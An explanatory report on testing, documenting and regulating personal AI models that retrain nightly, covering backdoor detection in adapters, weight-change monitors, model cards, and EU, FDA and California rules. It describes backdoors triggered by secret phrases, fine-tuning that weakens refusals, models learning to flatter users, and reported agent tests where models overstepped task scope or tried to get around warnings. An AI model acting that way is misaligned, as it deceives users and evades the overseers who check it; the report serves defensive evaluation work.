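The guarantee holds only if the test cases are a random sample from the task and the provider didn't use them to choose the box. The measure must also be bounded, as accuracy is. To be 95% confident, the provider has to subtract a sampling error of √(ln 20 / (2N)) from the worst-case score on N test cases. For 1,000 cases, that is 3.9 points, so a worst case of 90% on the sample guarantees 86.1% on the task. The guarantee doesn't cover other tasks, so a box that protects a model's ability to recognise hate speech could still allow dangerous medical advice.

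So far, the method has worked only on small networks or small parts of large ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on a handwritten-digit network with two small convolutional layers, on the last layer of the image classifier ResNet18, and on single layers that classify text using the fixed output of larger language models. They didn't certify a whole language model. The calculated ranges become looser with every layer, so in a deep network the method may allow almost no change to the early layers.

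A safe box can also leave a model little room to learn. In one test with digits, a model inside a plain box reached 20% accuracy on its next task. The best choice of weights to hold fixed raised this to 39%, or to 73% if the researchers could use some of the next task's data to make the choice. For a personal assistant, using such data would mean looking at what the user is about to teach it.

### Probes on internal activations

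Probes like those of Cao and colleagues take a model's internal numbers, or activations, as input, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. This saves most of the computation in a test. Chan lists probes among the methods that might still work for models that keep learning, and says they do about as well as language-model classifiers with a fraction of the computation. But she adds that researchers had not yet applied them to such models, and that they probably aren't enough alone.

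Those probes still detected harmful requests after fine-tuning, so a provider could fit one probe and use it to filter requests to many users' models. To test for weakened refusals, the provider would have to take the readings just before the reply begins, where fine-tuning did change them. It would also have to show that these readings can identify individual models with weakened refusals, since Cao and colleagues' figures are medians over many models.

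Probes also need examples of what they should detect. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) studied a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. A standard statistical method separated prompts with the phrase from other prompts when the data included 313 with the phrase, but not when it included ten. The provider has no examples of a fault that nobody has thought of.

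Zhong and Raghunathan's alternative starts from the change in the weights. It splits the change to a matrix into parts, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in which the update shifts the layer's output, and σ is the size of the shift. The monitor keeps the directions with the largest shifts and, as people use the model, measures how closely the model's activations line up with each. It raises an alarm when a value falls outside the range seen so far. In nine tests on models with backdoors, it flagged 93% to 100% of the outputs triggered by the secret phrase, with false alarms below 1%. It did less well on models trained to forget a topic, detecting 36% to 95% of questions about that topic.

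The monitor has to learn what is normal before it can be reliable. The paper proves that with t directions, the false-alarm rate after n ordinary requests is at most about 2t/n. A rank-8 adapter that changes two matrices in each of 32 layers has 512 directions, so it takes about 100,000 requests to guarantee a rate of 1% or less. The real rate may fall much sooner, but each night's new adapter has new directions, so the provider would have to start again. An unusual input also isn't necessarily harmful. In a personal model, the largest directions will mostly reflect things the user wanted it to learn.

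### Equivalent questions

Metamorphic testing doesn't need an answer key. The tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and checks that the answer stays the same. Chan's example is a self-driving car that should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. The test still works after the laws change, because it only compares the car's daytime and nighttime behavior.

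A tester could ask a personal assistant the same medical question in formal and casual language. To check for flattery, the tester could have the assistant review an essay that the user claims to have written, then the same essay with a stranger's name on it. If the base model gives noticeably different verdicts on 2% of such pairs and the updated model on 8%, the update has probably made it more flattering. The tester needs the base model's rate for comparison because language models' answers vary slightly anyway.

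Metamorphic tests miss consistent errors. A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests in any wording passes, and so does one that always gives the same wrong dose for a medicine. The tests can also flag a sound update as faulty. In Li's Engram method, a fact stored under one phrase may not be available under another, so a paraphrase test would flag the update even though the fact is correct. Chan found no use of metamorphic testing on continually learning models, so its false-alarm rate there is unknown.

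### Inspecting the adapter

An adapter is a small file, so it would be convenient to check it without running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, such as how much of the change lies in its largest direction. A simple classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters separated 50 new clean ones from 50 new backdoored ones without error. The result held for three models with two to three billion weights each.

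Even with a perfect score on 50 clean adapters, the classifier could have a false-alarm rate of about 6%, which would wrongly flag 60,000 sound updates a night for a million users. The classifier also needs labelled bad adapters for each base model, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that nobody tries to evade it. The clean adapters came from standard datasets, and a sound adapter trained on a year of one person's conversations could have quite different statistics.

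*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also separated good adapters from bad ones perfectly, using the overall size of the weight changes in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The paper argues for inspecting weights because behavioural tests take more work with every prompt and succeed only if the tester picks the right prompts. But size is a doubtful signal for personal models, since an adapter that has learned a lot about its user may also have larger weight changes.

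Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a method closer to what a provider would need. A script summarized each weight change in one page, listing the words it affected most. A language model then compared the summary with a short description of what the update was supposed to do. The base model had only 270 million weights. When training had changed all the weights, the language model flagged 40 of 47 bad updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the updates were LoRA adapters, which most personal models use, it flagged none of the 48 bad ones.

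Running the model worked much better. Bulut ran the base model and the updated one on six example tasks, which took only twelve forward passes, and listed the words that the update made more likely. With that list, the same reviewer caught 41 of the 48 bad adapters without knowing the secret phrase. Like the KL score that Paula and colleagues used, this method compares two models' predictions, but it also gives the reviewer some idea of what changed. It seems to be the best low-compute check for adapters so far, although six coding tasks won't reveal much about a change in medical advice.

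The reviewer depended on the brief: when it described the suspicious change as intended, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 fully trained updates. Personal updates don't come with a brief, but the method from Dennis and colleagues already produces a list of preferences, corrections and facts before each night's training. A reviewer could check the update against that list. This would catch changes that nobody asked for, but not mistakes in the list, such as the false claim about a Python function.

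### After a failed check

The provider's simplest response is to refuse the update, so the user keeps yesterday's model and loses a day of learning. But Dennis and colleagues retrain on all the data so far, so one bad day's material could make every later update fail too. If one day out of 90 is responsible, the provider can find it by repeatedly training on half of the remaining days. This takes about seven runs, or $35 at their estimate of $5 each, provided that the check is reliable and the fault doesn't depend on a combination of days.

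Sometimes the check finds a problem only after the user has had the model for weeks, and the provider has to roll back to an older checkpoint. OpenAI and Microsoft both keep the last three checkpoints of a fine-tuning job, but these come from successive passes through the same data. If a model's refusals have weakened slowly over a month, the provider needs a copy from before the weakening began. At the typical adapter size of 168 megabytes, seven daily, four weekly and twelve monthly copies would take less than 4 gigabytes per user.

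To undo a bad update, the provider has to subtract it from the weights and also remove the notes and queued training material that led to it. Otherwise the model will learn the same thing again in the next night's training. If many users share the weights that learned from the bad data, as in COPE, the provider can't roll them back for just one person.

Retraining with older material mixed in, a standard remedy for forgetting called replay, can save the new learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that keeping some data from earlier tasks improved their results in the harder settings, and that storing 15,000 examples worked best in the hardest one. To restore weakened refusals, the provider could mix in its own safety examples, which contain nothing private. To restore a lost skill or preference, it may need the user's old conversations, which it may have deleted. The update also takes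 about twice as long if half of the training material is old.

When a model fails a check, the provider has to tell the user something. A message that the model failed for "self-harm" is useful to a company's engineer, but someone who has talked to an assistant about their own self-harm could reasonably take it as a judgement on those conversations, or as evidence that somebody had read them.

### Who can run the check

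The provider of a hosted model has the base model, the adapter and usually the training data, so it can run all of these checks. If the model trains on a personal device, perhaps only that device can run them. A phone that generates ten tokens a second would need almost three hours to answer 330 safety prompts with 300 tokens each. It could easily run Bulut's twelve forward passes overnight. But the provider would have to send the test prompts with the base model, and the device's owner could read them, train on them or switch the check off.

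Better checks often need more private information. In the auditing experiment by Egler and colleagues, the training data was the most useful single source at a 1% false-alarm rate, and for a personal model the training data is the user's conversations. Checking only the weights can still reveal private information. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the main directions in public models' weight changes and found that the developers had trained them on maths, emoji and prompts for an image generator. The same method might reveal a user's illness from their adapter. The risk varies with the method, however. In Bulut's work, only 2 of 736 summaries of clean updates listed the word he tracked just because it had occurred in training.

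Microsoft evaluates each customer's updated model in a private workspace, in the same geography as the customer's service. It keeps only the verdict from the check, not the training data. This limits who can see the data, but outsiders have to trust Microsoft's verdict, and nobody can use the stored result to find out later why a model failed.

Some existing security techniques could let outsiders verify more. With remote attestation, a chip in the phone or server signs a statement of which program it ran, so the device could send the provider a signed "pass" without sending the adapter. Outsiders then have to trust the chip's maker. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the private inputs. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself, so it would suit a simple check, such as whether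 all the weights are inside a certified box, better than a test that requires the model to write hundreds of answers. Either technique can prove that the device ran the check, but neither improves the check itself.

An auditor can test the check without using real users' data by opening its own test accounts. It could give 100 of these accounts histories that are known to produce bad models, let the provider train on them, and count how many of the updates the check stops. If the check stops all 100, it probably misses fewer than 3% of updates from similar histories. The auditor could measure false alarms the same way, using harmless histories. For models that train on a device, it could run the test on its own phones.

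## What a model card can say about models that keep changing

Providers have to publish what they learn from testing, usually in a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the card as a one- or two-page record that accompanies a released model. One of their examples gives results for versions 1 and 5 of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated such comments much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with every release.

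If an assistant called Tern had 200,000 users, each with an adapter that trains every night, a new card for every update would mean 73 million cards a year. But as Chan points out, readers can't assume that the results in a single card written at launch still hold.

### Which fields survive

The original card has nine fields, and personal training affects them very unevenly.

*Model details* covers the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and contact address. Most of this stays the same for every Tern user, but the date and version don't. Readers use the version to match a known bug to the right model, but "Tern 3" would describe 200,000 different sets of weights.

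The *Intended use* section stays the most accurate, because a user's training doesn't change what the provider intended. Its list of unsuitable uses can still become outdated. For example, a card might warn against legal work even though a solicitor's corrections have made their own model quite good at it. The provider should also state what the updates are meant to teach, such as preferences and facts about the user's work, and what they should leave unchanged, such as refusals.

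*Factors* are conditions that may affect performance. For a face-recognition system, they include skin type, the camera and the lighting. For a personal model, the most important factors may be the length, language and subject of the user's history.

The *metrics* and *evaluation data* sections still apply if the test questions never enter anybody's training data, since the provider can then run the same test on any checkpoint. The provider also needs at least one new metric that measures the change from the reference model.

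*Training data* is harder to document. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to describe proprietary data fully, and ask for at least basic facts about the groups of people in it. Tern's provider can describe the base model's data as usual and explain what kind of material the nightly updates use, but it can't describe one user's data without also describing that user.

*Quantitative analyses*, the field for test results, needs the most revision because a single score describes only the base model. Mitchell and colleagues originally proposed breaking results down by group, with error bars, and a provider can report the spread across users' models in much the same way.

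Under *ethical considerations*, the toxicity card states that the model ignores a user's history for privacy reasons. Tern's provider would have to state that Tern uses a user's history and explain how it protects that history. The date or event after which the results no longer apply fits naturally under *caveats and recommendations*.

### What recent system cards cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, runs to more than 200 pages. Its results come from "the final snapshots" of the models unless a section specifies otherwise. The two products have the same weights but different safeguards, and each section states which of them Anthropic tested. In November, Anthropic again released one model with two sets of safeguards, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. In the Tern case, by contrast, one product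 name covers many sets of weights. The September card's table of contents includes child safety, model welfare and protein design, but has no heading for memory, personalisation or versions that customers fine-tune.

System cards now have change logs, though these mostly record changes to the document. Two days after publishing its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several charts that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has entries for three dates in its first month. One corrects the model's scores on a set of health questions because OpenAI had set up the test wrongly. A provider of personal models would also need a log of changes to the models, and should keep it separate. Otherwise a reader who sees a score fall from 74 to 71 can't tell whether the models got worse or somebody fixed a mistake.

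The same card has an appendix on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which work on a user's behalf for long periods. The appendix reports tests of how behaviour changes over a long sequence of work, though it doesn't discuss weight changes or personalisation. In one test, a dot did a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, and had to work out what it was allowed to do in each. With five tasks in between, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate overstep, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, 19.7% did. Part of the increase probably comes from more chances to go wrong. If every task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%.

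OpenAI also gave the underlying model time budgets of up to a simulated year. The simulated year consisted of a distant deadline, a clock and a way to wait, so it didn't give the model a year of experience. In a test of whether the model would respect warnings, it tried to get around them in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute budget and 15.0% with a one-year budget. OpenAI cautions that the lower figure may mean the model was less engaged with the task. For Tern, the format of the test with the extra tasks is more useful: a score after no updates, after 30 and after 90.

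### A base card that expires

The option that takes the least work is to keep the ordinary card for the base model and add an expiry condition, since the provider has already run the tests. The card describes the model every user started with, which is also the model they return to if the provider switches the adapter off.

Any expiry condition is a guess for now, but a limit on the number of updates makes more sense than a calendar date, because one person's model may be updated 300 times a year and another's six. The app could display the count: "Your assistant has had 212 updates since these tests." This would take almost no work to add, and it would stop people from reading the launch scores as a description of their own model.

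### A card for the update rule

All Tern users share one update rule, so the provider can describe it in a single document. The card would list what data the rule uses, which weights can change, what the training rewards, and the range of results in testing. For example, it might report that after 90 nights with 1,000 simulated users, the models complied with between 0.4% and 7% of harmful requests. Training the models for such a test would cost about $450,000 each time, and the provider would have to repeat the test after any major change to the rule. A reader would learn what the rule can do to a model, but not how often it does so in practice.

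*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) is an early proposal for a document of this kind. It gives three reasons why a series of model cards wouldn't be enough for a system that keeps learning. First, one update can undo earlier work to prevent harm, so somebody has to look at the whole sequence. Second, a model card doesn't record why the designers chose a way of learning, what they expected from it, or what evidence would show that they were wrong. Third, the interface can stay the same while the model behind it changes.

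A Reward Report has six sections:

- *System details*: who runs the system and when.
- *Optimisation intent*: what the system is supposed to get better at, and how this could go wrong.
- *Institutional interface*: who is affected, and how they can contest a decision.
- *Implementation*: the reward, the data and the learning method.
- *Evaluation*: the tests, and how far they apply to real use.
- *System maintenance*: how often the designers will revise the report, which events force an earlier revision, and a log of changes with the reasons for them.

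The second section is for performance metrics, which the designers optimise, and oversight metrics, which they watch without optimising. For Tern, a performance metric might be how rarely users correct an answer, and an oversight metric might be how often the model agrees with a user who is wrong. If corrections become rarer while false agreement rises, the assistant is probably learning to flatter users, but a card that reported only the correction rate would make it look as if the assistant were improving.

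Gilbert and colleagues' main example is a report they prepared with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and designed to improve from user feedback. The report's questions include how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who can veto its public operation. They also wrote reports for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project.

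A year later, Gilbert co-wrote *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023), which argues that Reward Reports can't track a system's performance on important metrics over time. The paper proposes taking regular snapshots of performance on a standard set of metrics, sorting users' complaints under the same headings, and feeding them into each new edition of the documentation. Mehta and colleagues base this on the environmental impact statement, which US agencies have had to write for major projects since 1970. Agencies had to answer every public comment, which opened up their decisions to outsiders, but one project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. The paper also reports that these statements often ended up justifying a project instead of holding anyone to account for its effects. The same could easily happen to a Reward Report, since the system's designers write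 it.

One change log could cover BlenderBot 3 because everyone used the same model. Tern has a separate model for each user, so its change log would need 73 million entries a year. A change log is therefore better suited to the update rule, which changes perhaps a few times a year, than to each user's model.

### A log for each user and a report on everyone

For each update, a log for one user's model would record the date, the version of the update rule, the starting checkpoint, the test results and a short description of what the model was meant to learn. The list that Dennis and colleagues' method produces before each night's training could serve as that description. At one kilobyte per entry, a year of logs for all of Tern's users would take up about 73 gigabytes, compared with about 34 terabytes for one night's adapters.

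Hardly anyone will read these logs until something goes wrong, but then they are the most useful of these documents. If an assistant starts giving the wrong dose for a medicine, its user can find the night it learned that dose and restore the version from the day before. But one user's log can't show how common the problem is across users, and it is full of private information.

A report on the whole population can show how common a problem is, because it gives the spread of results across a random sample of users' models. The provider has to test copies of those models and repeat the tests regularly. A regulator or a company choosing a product would probably learn more from this report than from any of the others. An individual user would learn only the odds that their own model has the problem.

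### Recording what each model came from

All of these documents depend on knowing which model came from which. *MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2024) is a system for recording this, modelled on Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. It stores models as points in a graph, joined by two kinds of link. A provenance link from A to B means somebody made B using A's weights. A versioning link means B replaced A in some role. If a provider replaces an image classifier with a larger one trained from scratch, the two have a versioning link but no provenance link, so a fault in the old model's weights can't have passed to the new one.

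Hao and colleagues also count distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one, as provenance, even when no weights carry over. When a phone migrates an adapter with *Heirloom*, the new adapter's record should therefore name the old personal model as a parent.

MGit can also choose a likely parent for a model that has none recorded. It compares the model with each one in the graph, counts the connections it would have to add or remove to turn one into the other, and divides that count by the total number of connections in both. If two networks have 100 connections each and turning one into the other takes 20 additions or removals, the score is 20/200, or 0.1. The model with the lowest score becomes the parent if it is similar enough. This would probably identify the base model of a merged Tern checkpoint. It is less likely to pick the right parent from hundreds of the same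 user's checkpoints, because they all have changes in the same layers. The training program can avoid this problem by recording the parent when it starts.

The record should include a hash of the parent model as well as its name. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, has a field for the parent's name, but a provider can refresh a base model without renaming it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's stored numbers, or weights, and it changes if any of them does. MGit uses hashes to avoid storing the same weights twice, and together with compression this cut storage by up to a factor of seven. But the compression rounds off small differences between parent and child, as long as accuracy stays within a set limit. Reference checkpoints should be stored as exact copies, because a model restored from this compression may differ slightly from the original, in which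 case its hash won't match.

### Version numbers

A version number for a personal model should distinguish small updates that the provider can undo from changes that require new tests. Tern could use a number such as 3.2.147, where 3 identifies the base model, 2 identifies the latest state of this user's model that passed a full test and became its reference, and 147 counts the nightly updates since then. The provider can undo any of those 147 updates by restoring a saved copy. With In-Cell Learning, rounding the weights to a new file would raise the middle number, because the provider could no longer recover the released file from the weights in use.

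Suppose update 141 taught a model something false, and the provider returns the model from version 3.2.147 to 3.2.140. The next update should be numbered 3.2.148, with 3.2.140 as its parent. If the provider called it 3.2.141, two different models would have the same number, and old test results could be attached to the wrong one. Updates 141 to 147 stay in the log, marked as withdrawn.

Version numbers show the order of the updates but not their size. If a new middle number means more testing, a provider has a reason to keep calling changes small. A fixed rule would help, such as a full test after every 90 updates or whenever drift passes a set limit. With 200,000 models training every night, the 90-update rule alone would require about 2,200 full tests a night. Software could run these tests, but people would only have time to review the failures.

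### A card for 200,000 models

Here is what a population card for Tern might look like, with invented results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Tern, a general assistant with 200,000 users' models |
| Reference checkpoint | Tern 3 base model with the adapter off, plus its full hash |
| Update rule | R7: each night, a rank-16 adapter trains on practice conversations that another model writes from the day's chats; the base model doesn't change |
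| Sampling | On 2 November 2026, an outside auditor drew 2,000 models at random from the 192,000 whose owners allow testing; all tests used copies with learning switched off |
| General ability, same 1,000 questions for all | Reference: 70%. Users' models: 65% at the 10th percentile, 69% at the median, 73% at the 90th |
| Users' own tasks | Reference: 62%. Users' models: 60% at the 10th percentile, 71% at the median, 80% at the 90th |
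| Refusals | 6 of 2,000 models failed by complying with more than 5% of harmful requests; 95% upper bound: 0.6% of the 192,000, or about 1,140 models |
| Not covered | The 8,000 users who opted out, notes stored outside the weights, and anything learned after 2 November |
| Void | On 31 January 2027, or earlier if the provider changes the base model or R7, or if a monthly test of 2,000 newly drawn models finds 12 or more that fail on refusals |

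Personal training helps the typical Tern user with their own work and lowers their model's general ability by a point. But at least one user in ten has a model that does worse on their own tasks than the reference does on average, and a card that reported only the median would not show this.

The last row sets the threshold at 12 failing models because a new sample of 2,000 would rarely contain that many unless the failure rate had risen. If the rate stays at 0.3%, the sample should contain about six failing models, and the chance of finding 12 or more is about 2%. If the rate triples, that chance rises to about 95%. A monthly sample of 500 would need a threshold of five to keep false alarms equally rare, and it would then miss a tripling more than half the time.

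The larger sample is practical to test. If Tern's training uses as much computing as the training in Dennis and colleagues' experiment, running all 2,000 models on the general questions and 330 harmful requests takes about as much computing as training six of them for one night.

This card is weakest on the 8,000 users who opted out. Their number is seven times the upper bound on the number of failing models, and the sample provides no evidence about them. An outside auditor draws the sample because a provider could make the results look better by choosing which models to test. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they doubted that standard formats would soon prevent misleading cards.

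### Who may read a user's record

A log detailed enough to be useful might contain private information, in entries such as "learned that the user takes ten units of insulin at breakfast". The owner should be able to read the whole log. The provider's support staff usually need only version numbers, dates and whether each test passed. An auditor investigating a complaint may need to read the full log, with the owner's permission.

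Removing the text doesn't remove all the private information. A sudden improvement on questions about bankruptcy suggests what the user has been discussing, and so does a failed check for self-harm. Replacing a fact with its hash doesn't always hide it either. There are only eight common blood types, so anyone who knows how the system words its entries could hash the entry for each type and see which hash matches.

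Logs are harder to handle for shared adapters, because the log of a team's model belongs to several people. One employee may need an entry to correct a mistake, but the same entry may show colleagues, or the employer who pays for the service, that another employee is ill or looking for a new job.

If a user closes their account, the provider should delete the log and the adapter. It could keep the version numbers and test results without the user's name, so that people can still check past population reports.

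Mitchell and colleagues suggest using differential privacy for published results, so that nobody can identify a person in the test data. This method adds random noise to a result so that it hardly depends on any one person. The more one person could change the result, the more noise the method adds. In an average of 2,000 scores between 0 and 100, one person can change the result by at most 100/2,000, or 0.05 points. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07 points, which no reader of Tern's card would notice.

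The same protection adds about 141 points of noise to one user's score on a 100-point scale, so a per-user record can't be both anonymous and useful. The lowest score in a sample also belongs to one person, which is a good reason for the card to give percentiles instead. The noise is about 14 points for the average of ten users. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for small groups, such as people who share both an age range and a skin type, because a model can serve such groups badly even when its overall average is good. With personal models, the provider may be unable to publish those results without exposing the people in the group.

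## When the law sees a new model, and who answers for it

A provider that publishes a card for 200,000 changing models still has to find out which of them legally count as new. A new model can require new documents and tests, and can make a different company responsible. The EU has the most detailed rules on this, and under them most personal training does not create a new model.

### A third of the original training

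Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets those duties. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

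Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives it its general abilities. Whatever the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the life of the same model. If somebody else changes it, they become the provider of a new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the change took more than a third of the computing that went into training the original:

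C_change > C_original / 3

Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure use a third of 10²⁵ operations if the Act classes the original as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes an earlier draft that would also have used the one-third test to decide when a provider's own new version counted as a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the threshold now applies only to downstream actors, meaning people and companies who modify someone else's model.

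Hardly anyone will cross the threshold. Those who do have to document only their change to the model, but they also have to publish a summary of the data they trained on. For a personal model, that would be a public summary of one person's conversations.

### A million adapters, and one at home

Suppose a provider hosts its own base model and trains an adapter every night for each of a million users. If each new set of weights counted as a model, the provider would make up to 365 million models a year. Under the guidelines, they are all one model because the provider does all the training. The provider still has to keep that model's documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess it continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines don't specify what up-to-date documentation would contain when a million adapters differ.

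The result is less clear if another company runs the same service on somebody else's open model. At the usual six operations per weight per token, training a base model with seven billion weights on 18 trillion tokens takes about 7.6 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.5 × 10²³. In the experiment by Dennis and colleagues, one night's training took about an hour and a half on a data-centre GPU, which is about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations if the GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second.

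| What counts as the change | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One user's adapter, one night | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0009% |
| One user's adapter, one year | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.3% |
| A million users' adapters, one night | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 times |

One user's model would take about 320 years to reach the threshold, but all the users' models added together would pass it on the first night. The European Commission compares "the modification" with the original training, but doesn't explain whether a million separate adapters are one modification or a million. Counting them separately seems better, because the threshold is meant to identify a model that has changed a lot, and each user's model contains only a small share of the training. If the company instead used the same total computing to train one set of shared weights on everybody's conversations, it would probably become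 a provider on the first night.

A person who trains an adapter at home is also far below the threshold. They don't meet the definition of a provider either. A provider must supply a model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge, and a person who keeps the adapter on their own computer doesn't supply it to anyone.

It can be hard to tell who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, the customer chooses the data but the provider usually keeps the weights. A footnote in the guidelines calls for a case-by-case decision and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. For a hosted assistant, that would suggest the provider is the modifier. The question is harder when a phone trains its own adapter overnight, because the owner holds the weights but the provider wrote the update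 rule.

The Commission doesn't seem to have revised the one-third rule in 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has published answers to companies' questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the answers make a modifier's duties depend on how much it modified the model and on operational control over the result. The larger change is that the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

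The computing used to modify a personal model is a poor measure of the danger. Cao and colleagues weakened models' refusals with short fine-tuning runs on harmless data, and none of those runs would have come near a third of the computing used in the original training. Hacker and Holweg make the same criticism and propose a second test alongside the one-third threshold. Under this test, anyone who modifies a model would assess the risks to everyone affected, and would become a provider if they found a major new one, however little computing the change took. Hacker and Holweg would usually count training on human feedback as a substantial change. On that view, a company whose assistant learns from each user's approval would probably become a provider even if each adapter were tiny.

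Hacker and Holweg's test catches more of the right cases but is much less predictable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without heavy paperwork. A company with a million adapters could apply Hacker and Holweg's test only once, to the update rule and the kinds of data it is likely to receive.

### High-risk systems that keep learning

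The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A system is the whole product around a model. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, documentation and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

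Without the exception in Article 43(4), a system that learned every night might need a new assessment every day. Under that exception, changes to a learning system don't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which gives the reasoning behind the rule, adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes at that point, so an unexplained promise that the system will improve with use wouldn't be enough.

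Suppose a recruitment system learns separately at each company that uses it. Its provider could document that learning may change only the weights given to skills and experience, that accuracy must stay above 88%, and that the gap in shortlisting rates between equally qualified men and women must stay within three percentage points. If the gap in one company's copy reaches five points, that copy falls outside the plan, even if the average gap across all companies is one point.

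CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, agrees that learning has to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but notes that providers can choose how broad to make that assessment. A broader assessment leaves more room for later learning, but the provider has to show at the outset that everything it covers is acceptable.

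CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would add to companies' work. The check seems worth the extra work for a model that trains every night.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment from July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

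Article 43(4) is little help with a general assistant, because there is normally no conformity assessment to compare the assistant with. Its use can still become high-risk. Hacker and Holweg think a company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system if its staff use ChatGPT for a first screening of even a few job candidates. CERRE is less sure about a recruiter who only uses an assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Personal learning would make this boundary harder to see. An assistant that starts by summarising CVs could learn from its owner's reactions to put the preferred candidates first, even though nobody decided to build a ranking tool.

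### Change plans for medical software

American law takes a similar approach to medical devices. In 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024.

A plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and delivering the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

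Suppose a plan allows a program that detects irregular heartbeats to retrain on recordings from a new type of sensor. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 95% of irregular heartbeats in recordings not used for training, and to raise no more false alarms than the current version. If the new version finds only 93%, the maker can't release it under the plan. Changing the program to diagnose a different disease needs a new application however well the new version performs, because the device has to keep its intended use.

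The guidance covers versions that differ between hospitals or patients. It calls these local adaptations, and calls changes that are the same on every device global. The maker should specify which kind it plans and whether updates will happen automatically, and then has to justify how it will test the updated versions. This is straightforward for a few hundred hospitals, each with enough patients for a proper test, but a single patient may never produce enough irregular heartbeats to show whether their version still finds 95% of them.

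A provider of a general assistant could borrow much of the protocol. It could fix its update rule in advance, set pass marks for each test, state what happens after a failure and tell users about updates. It couldn't list intended changes, as the protocol does, because users decide what to teach their assistants and most conversations have no agreed correct answer. It could instead list what must not change, for example by requiring that no user's model comply with more than 5% of harmful requests.

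An update can follow its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. An update to the first program stays within its plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the update also slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the alarm program may work less well even though nobody has changed it. A personal assistant that passes its conclusions to other software could cause the same problem.

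### California lets developers draw the line

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the developer's later fine-tuning counts towards that total. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model of this size or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one.

The statute sets no numerical threshold for a substantial change. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a change is substantial. A developer could therefore adopt a criterion that no nightly adapter would ever meet. But the criterion would be public, and critics could ask why, for example, a 10-point drop in refusals didn't count.

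Someone who trains an adapter for such a model at home has no duties under SB 53, because the law applies to developers who have themselves used, or plan to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.
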